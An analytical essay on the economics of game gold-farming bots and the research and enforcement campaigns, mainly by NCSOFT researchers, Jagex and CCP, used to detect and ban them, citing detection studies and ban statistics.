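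*The Financial Life (and Death) of an East European Gold Farm* (Heeks, 2011) describes a student, whom Heeks calls Goran, who farmed World of Warcraft and paid acquaintances to play on his accounts. Retail websites paid him $7.10 per 1,000 gold in March 2009 and $3.37 in January 2010. He was still making slightly more than the minimum wage for himself then, and by March 2010 he had nine people farming and a manager to oversee them.

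A year later one of the websites was offering only $1.00 per 1,000 gold, and Goran had left the business, partly to concentrate on his studies. He had paid his workers just over $7 for an eight-hour day. To cover that wage, a worker had to produce about 260 gold an hour at the January 2010 price and about 875 at the March 2011 price. Automation did not clearly solve this problem. Goran rented his accounts and a bot licence to a former worker, who also found it increasingly hard to make a profit and was likely to give up.

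The account in the earlier example would also have stopped paying for itself after these price falls. If it lasts 160 hours, a 48% fall in the value of an hour's gold brings its replacement ratio down to one, and Goran's price fell 53% in ten months. After a 79% fall, the account can't cover its running cost and loses money however long it lasts, and Goran's price fell 86% in two years. A farm could offset this by producing more gold per hour, but its competitors could do the same.

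### The price of what bots gather

Many farms also depend on a second price, the amount of gold that other players pay for the goods the bots gather. This price can fall even if gold keeps its value outside the game.

When gold farmers concentrate on one activity, the price of what they collect can fall. A Jagex manager gave Kotaku (2017) the example of Wine of Zamorak, an item in Old School RuneScape that both human farmers and bots can collect, and said its price had dropped from nearly 3,000 gold pieces to 1,500 that year. A farm that collected only this item would have lost about half its income, even if its bots and the price of gold had stayed the same.

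New World, an online game that Amazon released in September 2021, had a similar problem within weeks. Players told Kotaku and one another that bots were fishing and gathering materials around the clock, sometimes in the same places for weeks, and that resource prices were plummeting. Their reports didn't include price data showing how much of the fall was due to bots. Cheating had also disrupted the game's economy, and Amazon had paused parts of the economy several times.

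Sellers also arrived quickly in New World. About a month after the game's release, Mein-MMO's *In New World, a month after release, it's teeming with bots* found 10,000 gold on sale for €58.30 on eBay and for €32.90 from a professional seller. A farm that moves to a new game to escape low prices may have little time before others follow.

### How much gold can a farm sell?

Demand limits how much a farm can sell, even without competitors. Gold often can't leave the server that produced it, so a farm depends on the number of buyers there. Goran chose two busy World of Warcraft servers out of about 250 for this reason.

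A manual farm saves little by growing, because each extra worker needs another computer, connection and account. Heeks finds some savings in management, marketing and websites, but few in the farming itself. A bot farm can also spread the cost of a script across its accounts. But at 100 accounts the script is already a tiny part of the cost, so further growth saves almost nothing, while the extra gold can lower the price of everything the farm sells.

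Demand for gold limits how large a bot farm can grow. Heeks estimates that at least 4.4 million people bought gold in 2008. At the low end of his range, they spent about $200 million a year, of which about half would go to brokers. An account in the earlier example sells about $2,100 of gold a year if it runs all the time, so roughly 48,000 such accounts could have supplied every buyer in every game. With a replacement ratio of 2.5, a farm that started with ten accounts would reach that size in about two months if the price of gold stayed the same, but the price would fall long before then.

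## Which signals give bots away in games?

A farm earns more the longer its accounts last, so its income depends on how quickly the game's operator can tell a bot from a person. The operator can look for bot software on the player's machine and study how a character moves, what it repeats, whom it deals with, where its wealth goes and who seems to control the account. Bots tend to leave traces in all of these, mostly because behaving more like a person would cost the farm money.

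Most of the detailed research uses data from NCSOFT, the South Korean company that runs the online games Aion, Lineage and Blade & Soul. Several of the researchers worked there. Their detectors often agree with the company's judgments more than 90% of the time. This is limited evidence that they catch bots, because nobody has a complete list of bots to check against, and because most players are people, so a detector can be right about most accounts while missing many bots.

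### Software on the player's machine

The most direct method is to look for the bot program. Security software that comes with the game checks the computer's memory and the names of running programs for signs of known bots, much as antivirus software looks for viruses. Farms leave this evidence because their bots usually run on the same machines as the game.

Bot makers can easily get around security programs that run on players' computers, and these programs also slow down honest players' machines, according to Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2016) in *Multimodal Game Bot Detection using User Behavioral Characteristics*. *Show Me Your Account* (Park, Lee and Kim, 2019) reports that they often clash with antivirus software and cause crashes. An operator can instead interrupt play with a puzzle such as a CAPTCHA, but this annoys players, and farms can pay someone to solve it. Researchers have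 therefore concentrated on the logs on the operator's own servers, which bot makers can't edit.

### Timing and movement

A simple bot acts on a timer, so its commands reach the server at unusually regular intervals. *Identifying MMORPG Bots*, a study of the game Ragnarok Online, tested for this regularity, and also measured how bursty the traffic was over short and long periods and how it responded to changes in connection quality. Presumably a person slows down when the game lags and a timer doesn't. The researchers combined their tests in two ways. A cautious version flagged no human players in their data as bots, while a more aggressive one was meant to catch more of the bots.

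Movement gives bots away for a similar reason. A script that farms one place sends its character along the same route again and again, so an operator can record the character's position and measure how often the path repeats. *You Are a Game Bot!*, a 2016 security conference paper by Lee, Woo and colleagues, notes that this method needs very detailed position records, which take a lot of computation to process, and that a bot maker can easily add some randomness to the route.

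The simplest timing signal is the number of hours played. Most of the blocked players in Lee and colleagues' data were active for more than 130 of the 168 hours in a week, while many other players were active for less than 80. Farms run their accounts this long because an idle account earns nothing and may be blocked by the next day. In *Understand Watchdogs*, hours played per day was the most important feature for one of two detectors trained on Aion data. But some people also play very long hours, and detectors are liable to mistake them for bots.

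A farm can stay under a limit on playing time if its bots can make a profit in fewer hours. Lee and colleagues give an example from Lineage, where a month's subscription cost $25, the price of about 6 million gold. A bot earned at most 50,000 gold an hour, so it had to play at least 120 hours a month to cover the subscription. But on one new server, they found many bots that played less than 10 hours a week. Gold there sold for at least ten times the usual price, so a few hours were probably enough to make a profit. The number of these bots fell as the price of gold fell.

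### Repetition

Lee and colleagues' main signal is what they call self-similarity, which measures how much a player's activity varies over time. They calculate it in three steps:

1. Divide the player's log into five-minute periods and count how often each type of event occurs in each period.
2. Treat each set of counts as a vector and calculate its cosine similarity with a vector of ones. The result is 1 if every type of event occurred equally often, and lower if a few types dominated.
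3. Take the standard deviation of these results, σ, and calculate H = 1 − σ/2. A value of H close to 1 means that the player's activity hardly varied.

Suppose the log records only kills, pickups, rests and chat messages. A bot that makes 10 kills, 10 pickups and 2 rests in every period scores 0.77 each time, so σ is zero and H is 1. A person might match the bot in one period, only chat in the next, and do each of the four actions five times in the third. Those periods score 0.77, 0.5 and 1, which gives an H of about 0.90.

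The measure ignores which actions a player takes. Someone who only chats in one period and only rests in the next scores 0.5 both times, and so looks as repetitive as a bot. Someone who hardly plays can also get a high score, so Lee and colleagues added 13 other measures, including play time, character level and the number of trades.

They tested the system on players whom NCSOFT's staff had watched in the game. In Lineage, a randomly chosen bot scored higher than a randomly chosen person about 95% of the time. The figure was 99% in Aion and 94% in Blade & Soul. With self-similarity alone, the figures were 90%, 96% and 83%.

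In the final models for Lineage and Blade & Soul, the coefficient on self-similarity is negative. Taken at face value, this means that a more repetitive player is less likely to be a bot when the other measures are held equal. The paper doesn't explain this odd result. The measures overlap, which can make individual coefficients hard to interpret, but the negative coefficient still makes the case for self-similarity less clear than the overall results suggest.

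A farm could vary its bots' routines, but this would probably reduce its income. Lee and colleagues found that more repetitive players earned more game money, and that a little random activity barely changed the repetition score. People who play by hand for part of the day and run a bot for the rest are harder to catch, because their own play makes the week's activity look more varied.

The system is also slow. It worked best with five days of logs, though the researchers chose seven to fit the games' weekly maintenance. In the earlier example of a farm's finances, an account broke even after 63 hours, so a bot playing non-stop could earn enough for more than two replacements while the game's operator collected a week of data.

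An operator can also look for accounts that behave alike. *Human-AI Collaborative Bot Detection in MMORPGs* (Son and Kim, 2025) describes a system that NCSOFT researchers tested on three mobile games with about 200,000 daily players each. The system records how many minutes a character takes to reach each level, up to level 50. A neural network turns this history into a vector, and a clustering program picks out groups of at least three characters whose vectors are very close together. A farm produces such groups because it sends its new characters through the same quests and hunting grounds with the same script.

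The language model GPT-4o then examines the level-up times in each group and removes any character that looks like a person. Finally, an employee can check the progress curves before deciding whom to punish. The researchers tried giving GPT-4o the raw logs instead, but the results were unreliable.

The language model removed between 34% and 46% of the suspects, depending on the game. The characters left in each group had more similar login patterns, which suggests they were more likely to share an owner. But the researchers had no independent list of bots and people, so they couldn't measure how many of the removed characters were people. Some of the improvement may also have come simply from making the groups smaller. The study is better evidence that a language model can shorten a reviewer's list than that it removes the right characters.

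### Social behaviour

Most bots gain little from making friends. Kang and colleagues studied 49,739 Aion characters that had played for more than three hours between April and July 2010. NCSOFT had identified 7,702 of them as bots.

One of the researchers' measures was how varied a character's social interactions were. They counted seven kinds of interaction, such as trading, whispering and sending mail, and calculated the entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of interactions of each kind. A character that only trades scores 0, one that divides its interactions equally between two kinds scores 0.69, and one that uses all seven equally scores 1.95. Bots averaged 0.43 and people averaged 0.84.

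Some bots play in groups because they can kill monsters faster and protect one another. But they stay with the same few partners, while people in the Aion data had about 18 times as many partners on average. Bots also stay together longer. About 80% of them had average group sessions of more than 4 hours 10 minutes, while 80% of people averaged less than 2 hours 20 minutes. People's sessions are shorter because a group can usually finish a difficult mission within two hours.

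Chat is another possible signal, because bots from the same farm often write similar messages. Park and colleagues warn that some bots already produce plausible conversation. Language models would make this easier, so chat will probably become a weaker signal.

Kang and colleagues combined these social measures with others, such as the number of items a character gathered. People rarely collected more than 1,000 in a day, while 60% of bots collected more than 5,000. They started with 114 measures, kept the 62 most informative and trained several detectors on them. A random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, performed best.

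The detector's labels matched NCSOFT's list of banned accounts for 96.06% of characters (its accuracy). Of the characters it flagged, 95.6% were on the list (its precision). But it flagged only 74.2% of the listed bots (its recall), missing about 2,000. Labeling every character human would have caught no bots but still been 84.5% accurate.

### Flows of wealth

A farm has to collect its gold from many accounts before it can fill large orders. *Crime Scene Reconstruction* (Kwon, Mohaisen and colleagues, 2017) follows these transfers on one Aion server to try to find whole farms. It looks for "free money", which one character gives another without getting anything in return. *What Can Free Money Tell Us on the Virtual Black Market?* (Woo, Kwon and colleagues, 2011) had already suggested this approach. Friends sometimes give each other money too, but a farming character does little with its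 money except give it away.

Kwon and colleagues drew a network of the free transfers and calculated what share of each character's trades were free. They classified a character as a farmer if more than 80% of its trades were free and it met several other conditions, such as making at least 20 trades a month. For bankers, the threshold was 95%. They identified merchants, which sell the farm's goods for gold, partly by their position between other characters in the network.

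The free-money network included fewer than 10% of the characters in the trade network and 2% of the transactions, but 62% of the money that changed hands. This strongly suggests that unusual transfers carried much of the server's wealth, though it doesn't prove that all that money belonged to farms.

*No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* examined about 6 million transactions in Lineage from 2015 and 2016. A program divided the traders on one server into groups whose members traded mainly with one another, and the researchers sorted these groups by the shape of their trading networks. In a large star, a few central characters trade with hundreds of others, who hardly trade among themselves. NCSOFT had banned 65.6% of the members of these large stars for using bots. It had banned 23% of the members of small stars and 10% of the largest group, which consisted mostly of ordinary players.

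About three quarters of the characters in the large star-shaped trading networks played little and did few things. The researchers believe that farms kept these characters' hours short to avoid detection. If so, the farms had changed how the characters played, but their trades still formed a star.

The study also found long chains of characters, each passing its goods to the next. They made money by buying items at low prices and reselling them. The game charged a duty on characters that used its shops more than 40 times a week, so a trader that reached the limit handed its stock to another. The researchers counted the chains as professional sellers, but NCSOFT had banned only 10.6% of the characters in them, about the same share as among ordinary players. Either the company's methods missed these characters or most of them weren't bots.

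The researchers also compared the trades they suspected of being real-money sales with records from the two biggest Korean trading websites. The weekly numbers had a correlation of 0.47, compared with almost zero for other trades between groups. The link is real but loose, as the suspected trades account for only about 22% of the weekly variation on the websites. Some of the mismatch arises because the websites list the most a seller hopes to sell.

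Park and colleagues looked for bots in each character's financial history, without drawing a network. They used nine measures from Aion data for May 2010, such as the cash a character carried, the number of items it owned and the value of items it sent or received by mail. They cut each history into short sections and trained a neural network to tell bots from people. Its average accuracy was 94.7%, with a precision of 92.2% and a recall of 98.3%.

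These results may be too optimistic. The researchers shuffled their data before splitting it into training and test sets, and they don't mention keeping each character's sections in the same set. If overlapping sections of the same history were in both sets, the network could partly be recognising characters it had already seen.

### Account, device and payment records

Running a farm is cheaper if its machines share a building, an internet connection and a payment method. Each of these can link accounts that seem unrelated in the game.

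Kwon and colleagues started with 555 characters that met their strict trading rules. They then added characters that had traded with the group and logged in from neighbouring internet addresses, meaning those with the same first three of four numbers. This raised the total to 2,811, or 9.5% of the characters in the trade network. The trading requirement matters because students in a dormitory or customers in an internet café may share an address without being involved in a farm.

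Someone who hunted gold farmers for a game's operator described a simpler case in The Escapist. Four farmers gave their gold to the same low-level character within 24 hours. That character was on a separate account, but the same credit card had paid for it and for one of the farmers' accounts. The writer called this a lucky catch and admitted that perhaps only careless farmers make such mistakes.

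Payment records can also help clear human players. Lee and colleagues reduced false positives (legitimate accounts judged to be bots) by checking whether a suspect shared an internet address with known bots or had spent little money on the game.

### The bots that nobody caught

To test a detector, researchers need to know which accounts are bots. They usually rely on the game operator's earlier bans, so any bot the operator missed is labeled as a human player.

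Scoring a detector against the operator's bans can make it look better or worse than it is. Suppose a game has 100 bots and the operator has banned 60. A detector that finds exactly those 60 appears to have caught every bot, though it missed the same 40 as the operator. It scores higher than a detector that finds all 100, which appears to have made 40 false accusations.

Kang and colleagues acknowledge that NCSOFT's list of banned bots was incomplete. The characters that their detector seemed to have flagged by mistake behaved very much like the banned bots, and a closer look at these characters' weekly activity showed that some of them were bots too.

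The list may also have included people. *Understand Watchdogs* used Aion data from almost the same dates, with 49,530 players, including 6,213 bots. Kang and colleagues' data had 209 more players and 1,489 more bots. If both datasets describe the same server, at least 1,280 characters must have been relabelled from "bot" to "human", about one in six of the original bots. Neither paper explains the difference, but *Understand Watchdogs* mentions that NCSOFT corrected its labels when, for example, customers' complaints revealed a mistake.

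Lee and colleagues tried to avoid the problem by having staff, invisible in the game, watch randomly chosen players. At least two observers judged each player, and the researchers kept only unanimous judgments. This produced a cleaner list of 650 bots and 549 people, but it left out the players who were hardest to judge. These could include people who play all day and bots that imitate people well, the cases that matter most to an operator.

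Network studies have a similar weakness. Kwon and colleagues considered their strict rules completely reliable, partly because none of the characters they identified had appealed against a ban. But a wrongly banned player might give up without appealing. In a separate check, the researchers started with random characters from the ban list and used their method to find others. Of the 692 characters they found, 601 (about 87%) were on the list. The other 91 could have been undetected farmers or innocent players, and the check doesn't measure how many farmers the method missed.

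Ahmad, Keegan and colleagues (2013), in *Guilt by association?*, tried to fill in missing labels by labeling players as gold farmers if they were connected to known farmers or behaved like them. This approach could find more members of a known farm, but it would probably miss a farm that has no ties to known farms and works differently.

The studies are also not fully independent of each other. Four of the Aion studies use data from the spring and summer of 2010, and the other main studies use other games from the same company. Good results in several papers may partly reflect the habits of the same farms.

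### How often is a flag right?

Even with perfect labels, an operator can't work out from accuracy alone how many of its bans would hit innocent players, because that also depends on how common bots are.

Suppose a detector catches 96% of bots and wrongly flags 1% of people. In a game with 100,000 accounts, 5% of them bots, it flags 4,800 bots and 950 people, so about 83% of the flagged accounts are bots. If only 0.5% of the accounts are bots, the same detector flags 480 bots and 995 people, so only about 33% of the flagged accounts are bots and the rest belong to innocent people.

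The same calculation, applied to the published results for two of the Aion detectors, gives roughly the share of people they flagged, if the labels were correct.

| Detector | Bots caught | People flagged | Flags that are right if 5% are bots | Flags that are right if 0.5% are bots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example | 96% | 1% | 83% | 33% |
| Kang and colleagues | 74.2% | about 0.63% | 86% | 37% |
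| Park and colleagues | 98.3% | about 9.3% | 36% | 5% |

Park and colleagues' detector catches many more bots, but it would be a poor basis for automatic bans. Its 92.2% precision comes from data in which about half the examples were bots, and few games have that high a proportion. The detector is better suited to the use the researchers intended, which is to produce a list of suspects for further checks.

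Some servers have many bots, and a flag on one of those servers is more likely to be correct. The ban rates and group sizes in *No Silk Road for Online Gamers!* imply that NCSOFT had banned about 35% of the traders on the server studied, which the researchers chose because real-money trading seemed especially active there. If the operator removes most of the bots from such a server, a larger share of its later flags will be wrong unless it makes the test stricter, which lets more bots through.

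Players banned by mistake may leave, complain or sue. Son and Kim cite legal disputes as a reason to keep human reviewers involved and show them evidence they can understand. But reviewing accounts takes time. In the example with 0.5% bots, staff would have to examine about three accounts for every bot they found.

### Are wealth flows harder to disguise than movement?

Gold transfers are arguably harder for a farm to hide than the way its bots move. A bot can change its route to the ore without losing much income, but the farm can't get paid unless its gold reaches a customer. Each farming account holds only a little gold, so the farm has to combine gold from several accounts to fill large orders. These transfers pass through the game operator's servers, which log them. Park and colleagues similarly distinguish between a bot's movement and chat, which will probably be unusual, and its wealth,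 which has to change if the bot is doing its job.

A farm can still make the pattern less obvious, but each method has a drawback. If it spreads its gold over more bankers, each one receives from fewer accounts, but the farm has to maintain more characters that earn nothing. If every bot sells directly to customers, the gold doesn't have to be collected in one place, but the farm has to arrange many more sales and exposes every account to strangers. The farm can also disguise transfers as ordinary purchases, but then it usually has to pay fees or risk someone else taking the offer.

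The network studies support part of this argument. In Kwon and colleagues' data, most of the money moved through free transfers, and bans were much more common in the large star-shaped networks in Lineage than among ordinary players. Lee and colleagues found that blocked players had less wealth than others even though they played for longer, presumably because they had passed it on.

But the studies don't show that a farm has to leave such a pattern. Kwon and colleagues looked for farms by searching for one-sided transfers, so it isn't surprising that the farms they found made many of them. They left out trades through the game's shops and sales agents, where a farm could disguise a transfer as a sale. *Trading Behind-the-Scene* studies farming networks that use auction houses, which suggests that looking only at one-sided transfers is not enough. Kwon and colleagues also report that farms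 changed their trading patterns after bans.

Innocent players' trades can look suspicious too. When Kwon and colleagues followed the trades of the three most suspicious characters up to two steps away, they found 92 farmers, 15 bankers and 71 ordinary characters. If an operator had banned everyone in that network, 40% of the bans would have been wrong. In *Detecting Real Money Traders in MMORPG by Using Trading Network*, Fujita, Itsuki and Matsubara consider how much currency a community exchanges as well as who trades with whom. This could help distinguish a farm from a group of friends, though a rich guild might still look suspicious.

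None of these studies compares the cost of disguising a farm's trades with the cost of disguising its movement. The argument is plausible and fits the evidence, but nobody has tested it directly.

Wealth flows also reveal bots later than movements do. A game's operator can see how a bot moves in its first hour, but the bot's gold attracts attention only once the bot transfers it. If the operator needs to see several transfers to be sure, the farm may already have sold enough gold to replace the account.

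## What has happened when game operators fought back?

Game operators have several times reported clearing most of the bots out of a game, and the bots have usually come back. How soon they returned depended on what the operator had changed, so each campaign gives rough evidence of what a farm can survive. The evidence is rough because the operators supplied most of the figures and often changed several things at once.

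### Taking away free trade

By late 2007, Jagex thought that bots and gold sellers threatened RuneScape's survival, so it decided to stop the sellers from delivering their gold. Jagex argued in *Trade and Drop Changes* that the only way to do this was to end "unbalanced trade", in which one player hands over far more than they get back. Every delivery of farmed gold is an unbalanced trade, because the customer pays outside the game.

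In January 2008, Jagex blocked unbalanced trades for all RuneScape players, as its *Unbalanced Trade Removal* announced. Players could still use the central exchange, but only at prices within 5% of an item's market price. Jagex also limited the stakes in duels. It ended fights between players in the Wilderness, an open area where a gold seller could let a customer kill the seller's character and pick up its gold, according to Engadget's *RuneScape's wilderness PvP and free trade have returned* (2011).

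The change greatly restricted honest players, who could no longer give a friend an expensive present. In *A Word About Our Updates*, Jagex warned that it would be tough on law-abiding players and that the company would not gain money or members from it. The same post reported a "dramatic reduction" in real-world traders, even before the last part of the change took effect.

The restriction also led some cheats to run bots on their main characters, because they could no longer gather gold on throwaway accounts and transfer it. That suited Jagex, because those players had much more to lose from a ban. Jagex's *Macro-detection systems update* reports that the game had far fewer bots than a year earlier, and that the company banned more than 500 high-level accounts in part of one month. But Jagex didn't publish before-and-after counts of active bots.

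The restriction lasted three years. Jagex held a referendum in which players cast 1.2 million votes, more than 91% of them for bringing back free trade and the Wilderness (Jagex's *RuneScape Wilderness and Free Trade to return on February 1st* (2011)). The company believed it could now detect cheating quickly enough to allow this, according to Caoili (2011). By October 2011 it had changed its mind. In Jagex's *Update on our ongoing battle against bots*, chief operating officer Daniel Clough called the extra botting an "inevitable" result of the decision and admitted that the company was losing the war against bots.

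This is the most informative of the campaigns because Jagex both imposed the restriction and withdrew it, and botting fell and then rose as expected. Bots and detectors also changed over those three years, so the restriction may not explain the whole difference. Still, although farms could gather as much gold as before, the restriction took away an easy way to deliver it to customers, which every gold farm needs.

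### The mass removal of 2011

On 25 October 2011 Jagex released an update code-named ClusterFlutterer. It altered the game's program to disable "reflection" bots, which read the game's state directly from that program while it runs. Jagex predicted in *Bot-Busting and Bonuses For All* that the update would stop 98% of the game's bots.

The immediate effect seems to have been very large. Player activity fell by 60%, and new accounts from China and Korea dropped from 173,000 a week to 953, according to Jagex figures in PC Gamer's *Runescape bot nuking event bans 1.5 million bots in one day*. The headline's figure is less certain, because Jagex had already announced 1.5 million recent bans several days before the update, and reporters may have attributed that earlier total to a single day. PC Gamer also reports 7.7 million bans "since Tuesday".

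Paying members held about 150,000 of the banned accounts, and Jagex gave up $750,000 a month in revenue from them, or $5 per account, according to Engadget's *RuneScape* (2012). The update also made the game lag for honest players, and Jagex was still fixing the last of these problems in January 2012.

Clough told an interviewer for Engadget's *Free for All* (2011) that he was "extremely confident" the game would stay free of bots. But Jagex's chief executive, Mark Gerhard, later wrote as Mod MMG in *Mod MMG on Myths and Misconceptions* that 95% of the bots had disappeared overnight but their numbers had returned to the old level within a year. By September 2012 Jagex was holding public trials of bot users inside the game, with exile to a place called Botany Bay as the final punishment (bit-tech's *Runescape initiates bot-hunter trials*).

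The bots returned partly because the update attacked one particular way of building them. Other bots read the picture on the screen, as a person does, and Jagex was still looking for ways to remove these in early 2012. The old accounts were also easy to replace, since farms had been creating 100,000 to 200,000 a day, mostly in the free version of the game.

Jagex tried to make those free accounts less useful. In *Anti-Gold-Farming Measures*, Gerhard announced in November 2011 that new free accounts could give away goods worth only 25,000 coins a day until they bought a membership. This was much narrower than the 2008 restriction. It spared existing players and still let newcomers receive gifts, but a farm now had to pay for each account it used for large deliveries.

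The returning bots were also banned sooner. Before the update, a ban took several weeks and multiple player reports, according to Mod MMG. From 2013, Jagex supposedly detected every bot within hours, with "100% certainty". That is hard to believe, since an operator can't count the bots it has missed, and Jagex said in 2017 that some escaped detection in Old School RuneScape.

After detecting a bot, Jagex waited a few days before banning it, and varied the delay so that bot makers couldn't work out what had given them away. But the bot could keep earning during the delay. In the earlier example of a farm's finances, an account pays for itself after about 63 hours, so a three-day delay would let a detected bot earn enough to buy its replacement.

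### EVE Online's Unholy Rage

CCP, the Icelandic company that runs EVE Online, had tried a mass ban two years earlier. It tested its methods in March 2009 by banning about 3,000 accounts, then spent months watching currency sellers and the bots that supplied them (CCP's *Unholy Rage*). On 22 June it closed about 6,200 paying accounts during scheduled maintenance (Engadget, 2009).

Those accounts made up about 2% of the game's active accounts, but processor load per user fell by 30% after the bans, according to The Escapist. The average number of users online dropped from 31,707 to 27,333 in nine days. *Happy Rage Against Bots Day* (nosygamer, 2012) concludes from this 13.8% fall that nearly one in seven characters online had been a bot. This assumes that the bans caused the whole drop. That is plausible, because it would mean each banned account had been online for about 17 hours a day, which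 is normal for a bot.

CCP's campaign did little harm to honest players. When The Escapist wrote about it, CCP had found fewer than a dozen mistaken bans, and players could mine minerals that bots had been collecting around the clock.

According to nosygamer, the campaign eventually led to more than 30,000 bans, many of repeat offenders. A year and a half after the first wave, CCP was still banning hundreds of accounts a week (GM Grimmi, *Raging on*, 2010). In June 2026 it banned 3,165 accounts for using bots and similar software (CCP, *Monthly Ban Report*, 2026). Unlike Jagex's update, Unholy Rage did not change the game's code, so a farm could go back to work with the same bot once it had new accounts.

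### Suing the people who make bots

Operators have also taken bot makers to court. The best-known case concerned Glider, a bot for World of Warcraft. In *MDY Industries v. Blizzard* (2010), a US appeals court decided that players who used Glider broke their contract with Blizzard, the game's operator, but did not infringe its copyright. The court still held Glider's maker liable on one point, because the bot evaded Blizzard's detection software and US law forbids selling tools that get around certain technical protections.

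Jagex fought a similar case for two years against Mark and Eric Snellman, who made a RuneScape bot called iBot, and won on every count. Under the settlement terms that Jagex published in January 2012, the Snellmans had to pay an undisclosed sum, stop making bots, and hand over their websites, their code and their customers' details. They would owe at least $1 million if they broke the terms. They also had to identify people who had written and sold scripts for iBot, so the lawsuit gave Jagex information about many other bot users. But it also left the company with a "seven figure bill", according to Gerhard's statement in Engadget.

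Another court case closed RSBot and the Powerbot website in October 2020 (Mein-MMO's *MMORPG RuneScape fights hard against bots*). Jagex still banned millions of accounts in 2023. Lawsuits can permanently remove a product without directly harming honest players. But they don't reduce the demand for gold, and they do little against a farm that writes its own software and doesn't sell it.

### Selling gold officially

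Operators can also compete with gold farmers. In EVE Online, a player can buy an item called PLEX for real money and sell it for game currency to another player, who uses it to pay for a subscription. Blizzard's WoW Token and RuneScape's bonds work in much the same way. The first player gets currency that the second has already earned, so the sale doesn't create any, and the operator gets the real money.

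Jagex introduced bonds in September 2013 at £3 each. The company said they soon cut the wealth produced by gold farming by more than 80% (MCV, *Jagex chokes RuneScape gold farmers with Bonds system*). To limit repeated resale, Jagex charges players 10% of a bond's market value if they want to pass on one they got from someone else (Mod MMG, *An Important Message from Mod MMG*).

The 80% figure covers the period just after the launch, and Jagex didn't explain how it had measured farmed wealth. The company was also improving its bot detector at the time, so bonds may explain only part of the change. Old School RuneScape later adopted bonds and still has a serious bot problem.

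Official sales limit what farmers can charge, but a farm with low enough costs can undercut the official price. In 2018, unofficial sellers of Old School RuneScape gold charged less than half of what the same amount cost through bonds. Bonds also help farms in one way, because a bot can use gold to buy its own membership. The drawback of official sales for honest players is that people with more money outside the game can now buy advantages inside it with the operator's approval.

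### Punishing buyers

The case for punishing buyers is that a buyer's account can represent years of play, while a bot account may be worth a few dollars. In an early campaign, Jagex permanently banned 2,300 gold buyers in one week without warning, including one whose character had spent more than 140 days in the game (Jagex's *Bots and Real-World Trading Update*).

Jagex seems to have relaxed this policy later. Its *Game Integrity* (2021) said the company was now able to "begin to clamp down on buyers", and Jagex gave those it had identified a single warning. It made the penalties harsher again in September 2025 to reduce demand for gold and so the value of botting (Jagex's *Player Support Roadmap* (2025)). Blizzard also issued bans during the beta test of WoW Forever in autumn 2026, then warned players that its position on real-money trading was "crystal clear" (GamesRadar+, *Blizzard warns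 WoW Forever players*).

CCP takes back the value of whatever a player bought. If the player has already spent the currency, their balance can go below zero. This makes buying currency a bad deal without necessarily ending an honest customer's subscription.

None of these companies has published evidence that penalties reduced sales. A good test would compare the unofficial price of gold before and after a rule change. If the penalties deterred buyers, the price should fall even if farms produced no more gold than before. Harsh penalties may fail if players don't expect the operator to apply them. *On Crimes and Punishments in Virtual Worlds* (De Paoli and Kerr, 2011) found that players of the game Tibia saw the failure of punishment as one reason bots had spread.

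### Old School RuneScape from 2023 to 2026

Jagex's biggest recent campaign is in Old School RuneScape. Its *Bots, Bans and Appeals* reports that the company banned more than 6.9 million accounts in 2023, but doesn't say how many were in Old School. In early 2024, Jagex was banning about 67,000 Old School accounts a week and removing about 900 billion gold pieces.

By the spring of 2025, Jagex had banned 746,617 accounts for botting (Jagex's *Player Support is Changing* (2025)). Jagex's *Player Support* (2025), the company's December roundup, reports 4.29 million Old School bans and 26.8 trillion gold pieces removed over the whole year. Even allowing for bans unrelated to botting, the monthly rate must have more than doubled after the spring.

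The gold Jagex removed in a year equalled about six days of trade at the 2021 rate, when players traded about 4.5 trillion gold pieces' worth of goods a day. Jagex removed about 6.2 million gold for each ban, compared with 13.4 million in early 2024. The lower figure might mean that Jagex was catching bots earlier, before they had gathered much, but it could equally mean that farms were emptying their accounts more often.

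About 139,000 of the bans in 2025 were for real-world trading, though Jagex didn't separate buyers from sellers. In December it introduced a new model for detecting sellers, which it described as very successful.

Jagex banned more than 6.2 million accounts from the start of 2026 to the start of June, or roughly 41,000 a day, according to Notebookcheck's *Old School RuneScape finally feels fair again* (2026). The company reportedly removed about 8 trillion gold pieces in April. For one owner of many bots, bans reportedly came within hours, down from days or weeks.

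Some evidence comes from outside Jagex. SirPugger, a YouTuber who investigates bot farms, visited a spot that bots used to crowd and found none for the first time in 20 years of playing. The areas where bots had killed green dragons and hunted black chinchompas were also empty. Prices of the items bots gathered most had risen by 40–90%. FlippingOldSchool, a YouTuber who follows the game's markets, attributed the shift to a change in how Jagex has banned bots since the start of the year.

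These observations are more persuasive than the ban totals, because a real fall in botting should empty the farming areas and raise prices. The cause is unclear, since the harsher penalties for buyers, the model for detecting sellers and the faster bans were all introduced within a few months of one another. Some bots were still running simple scripts in the free areas, and Notebookcheck reports that other bot owners had stopped farming but were holding large reserves of accounts. The bots of 2011 took up to a year to return, so after a few good months in 2026 it is too early to tell whether this campaign's effects will last.

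### What does a ban count measure?

Operators publish ban counts more often than any other figure, but ban counts are a poor measure of how many bots are in a game. CCP, for example, closes every account an offender owns, including those that never ran a bot. It also suspends hundreds or thousands of automatically created accounts at a time, most before they ever log in.

Bans can rise while the number of active bots falls. If the number of active bots is steady, it equals the number banned each day multiplied by the average account lifetime in days. Jagex banned roughly 12,000 Old School accounts a day in 2025. If each had lasted a week, about 84,000 bots would have been running at once. If the 41,000 banned each day in 2026 had each lasted eight hours, fewer than 14,000 would have been running, a drop of over 80% even though daily bans more than tripled.

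The lifetimes in this calculation are invented, though they fit the report of bans within hours. If the lifetime had been the same in both years, the ban counts would mean that the number of bots had more than tripled. An operator could let outsiders judge its success by publishing the median account lifetime and the amount of gold that leaves an account before its ban.

The number of players online is also easy to misread. Gerhard calculated that one bot playing all day adds as much to the average number online as 12 ordinary players, who play for about two hours each. If the 60% fall in activity in 2011 came entirely from bots, bots could have made up as few as one in nine accounts that played on a given day.

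### Do the surviving bots get richer?

Removing bots raises the price of the goods they gathered, which helps any farm that survives. Prices rose 40–90% in 2026. In the earlier example, a 40% rise in the value of an hour's output would cut the break-even lifetime from 63 hours to 42, and a 90% rise would cut it to 30.

This gives farms a strong reason to come back when enforcement weakens, and may be why some owners kept accounts in reserve. But higher prices can't make a farm profitable if the game operator closes its accounts fast enough. An account that lasts only eight hours would pay for itself only if the value of an hour's output rose from $0.30 to about $1.94.

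A farm that uses free accounts, however, pays almost nothing for each one, so it can make a profit in a few hours, even from a simple activity that earns very little. This would explain why the bots that Notebookcheck found still at work in 2026 were in the free areas.

### How many of the bans were mistakes?

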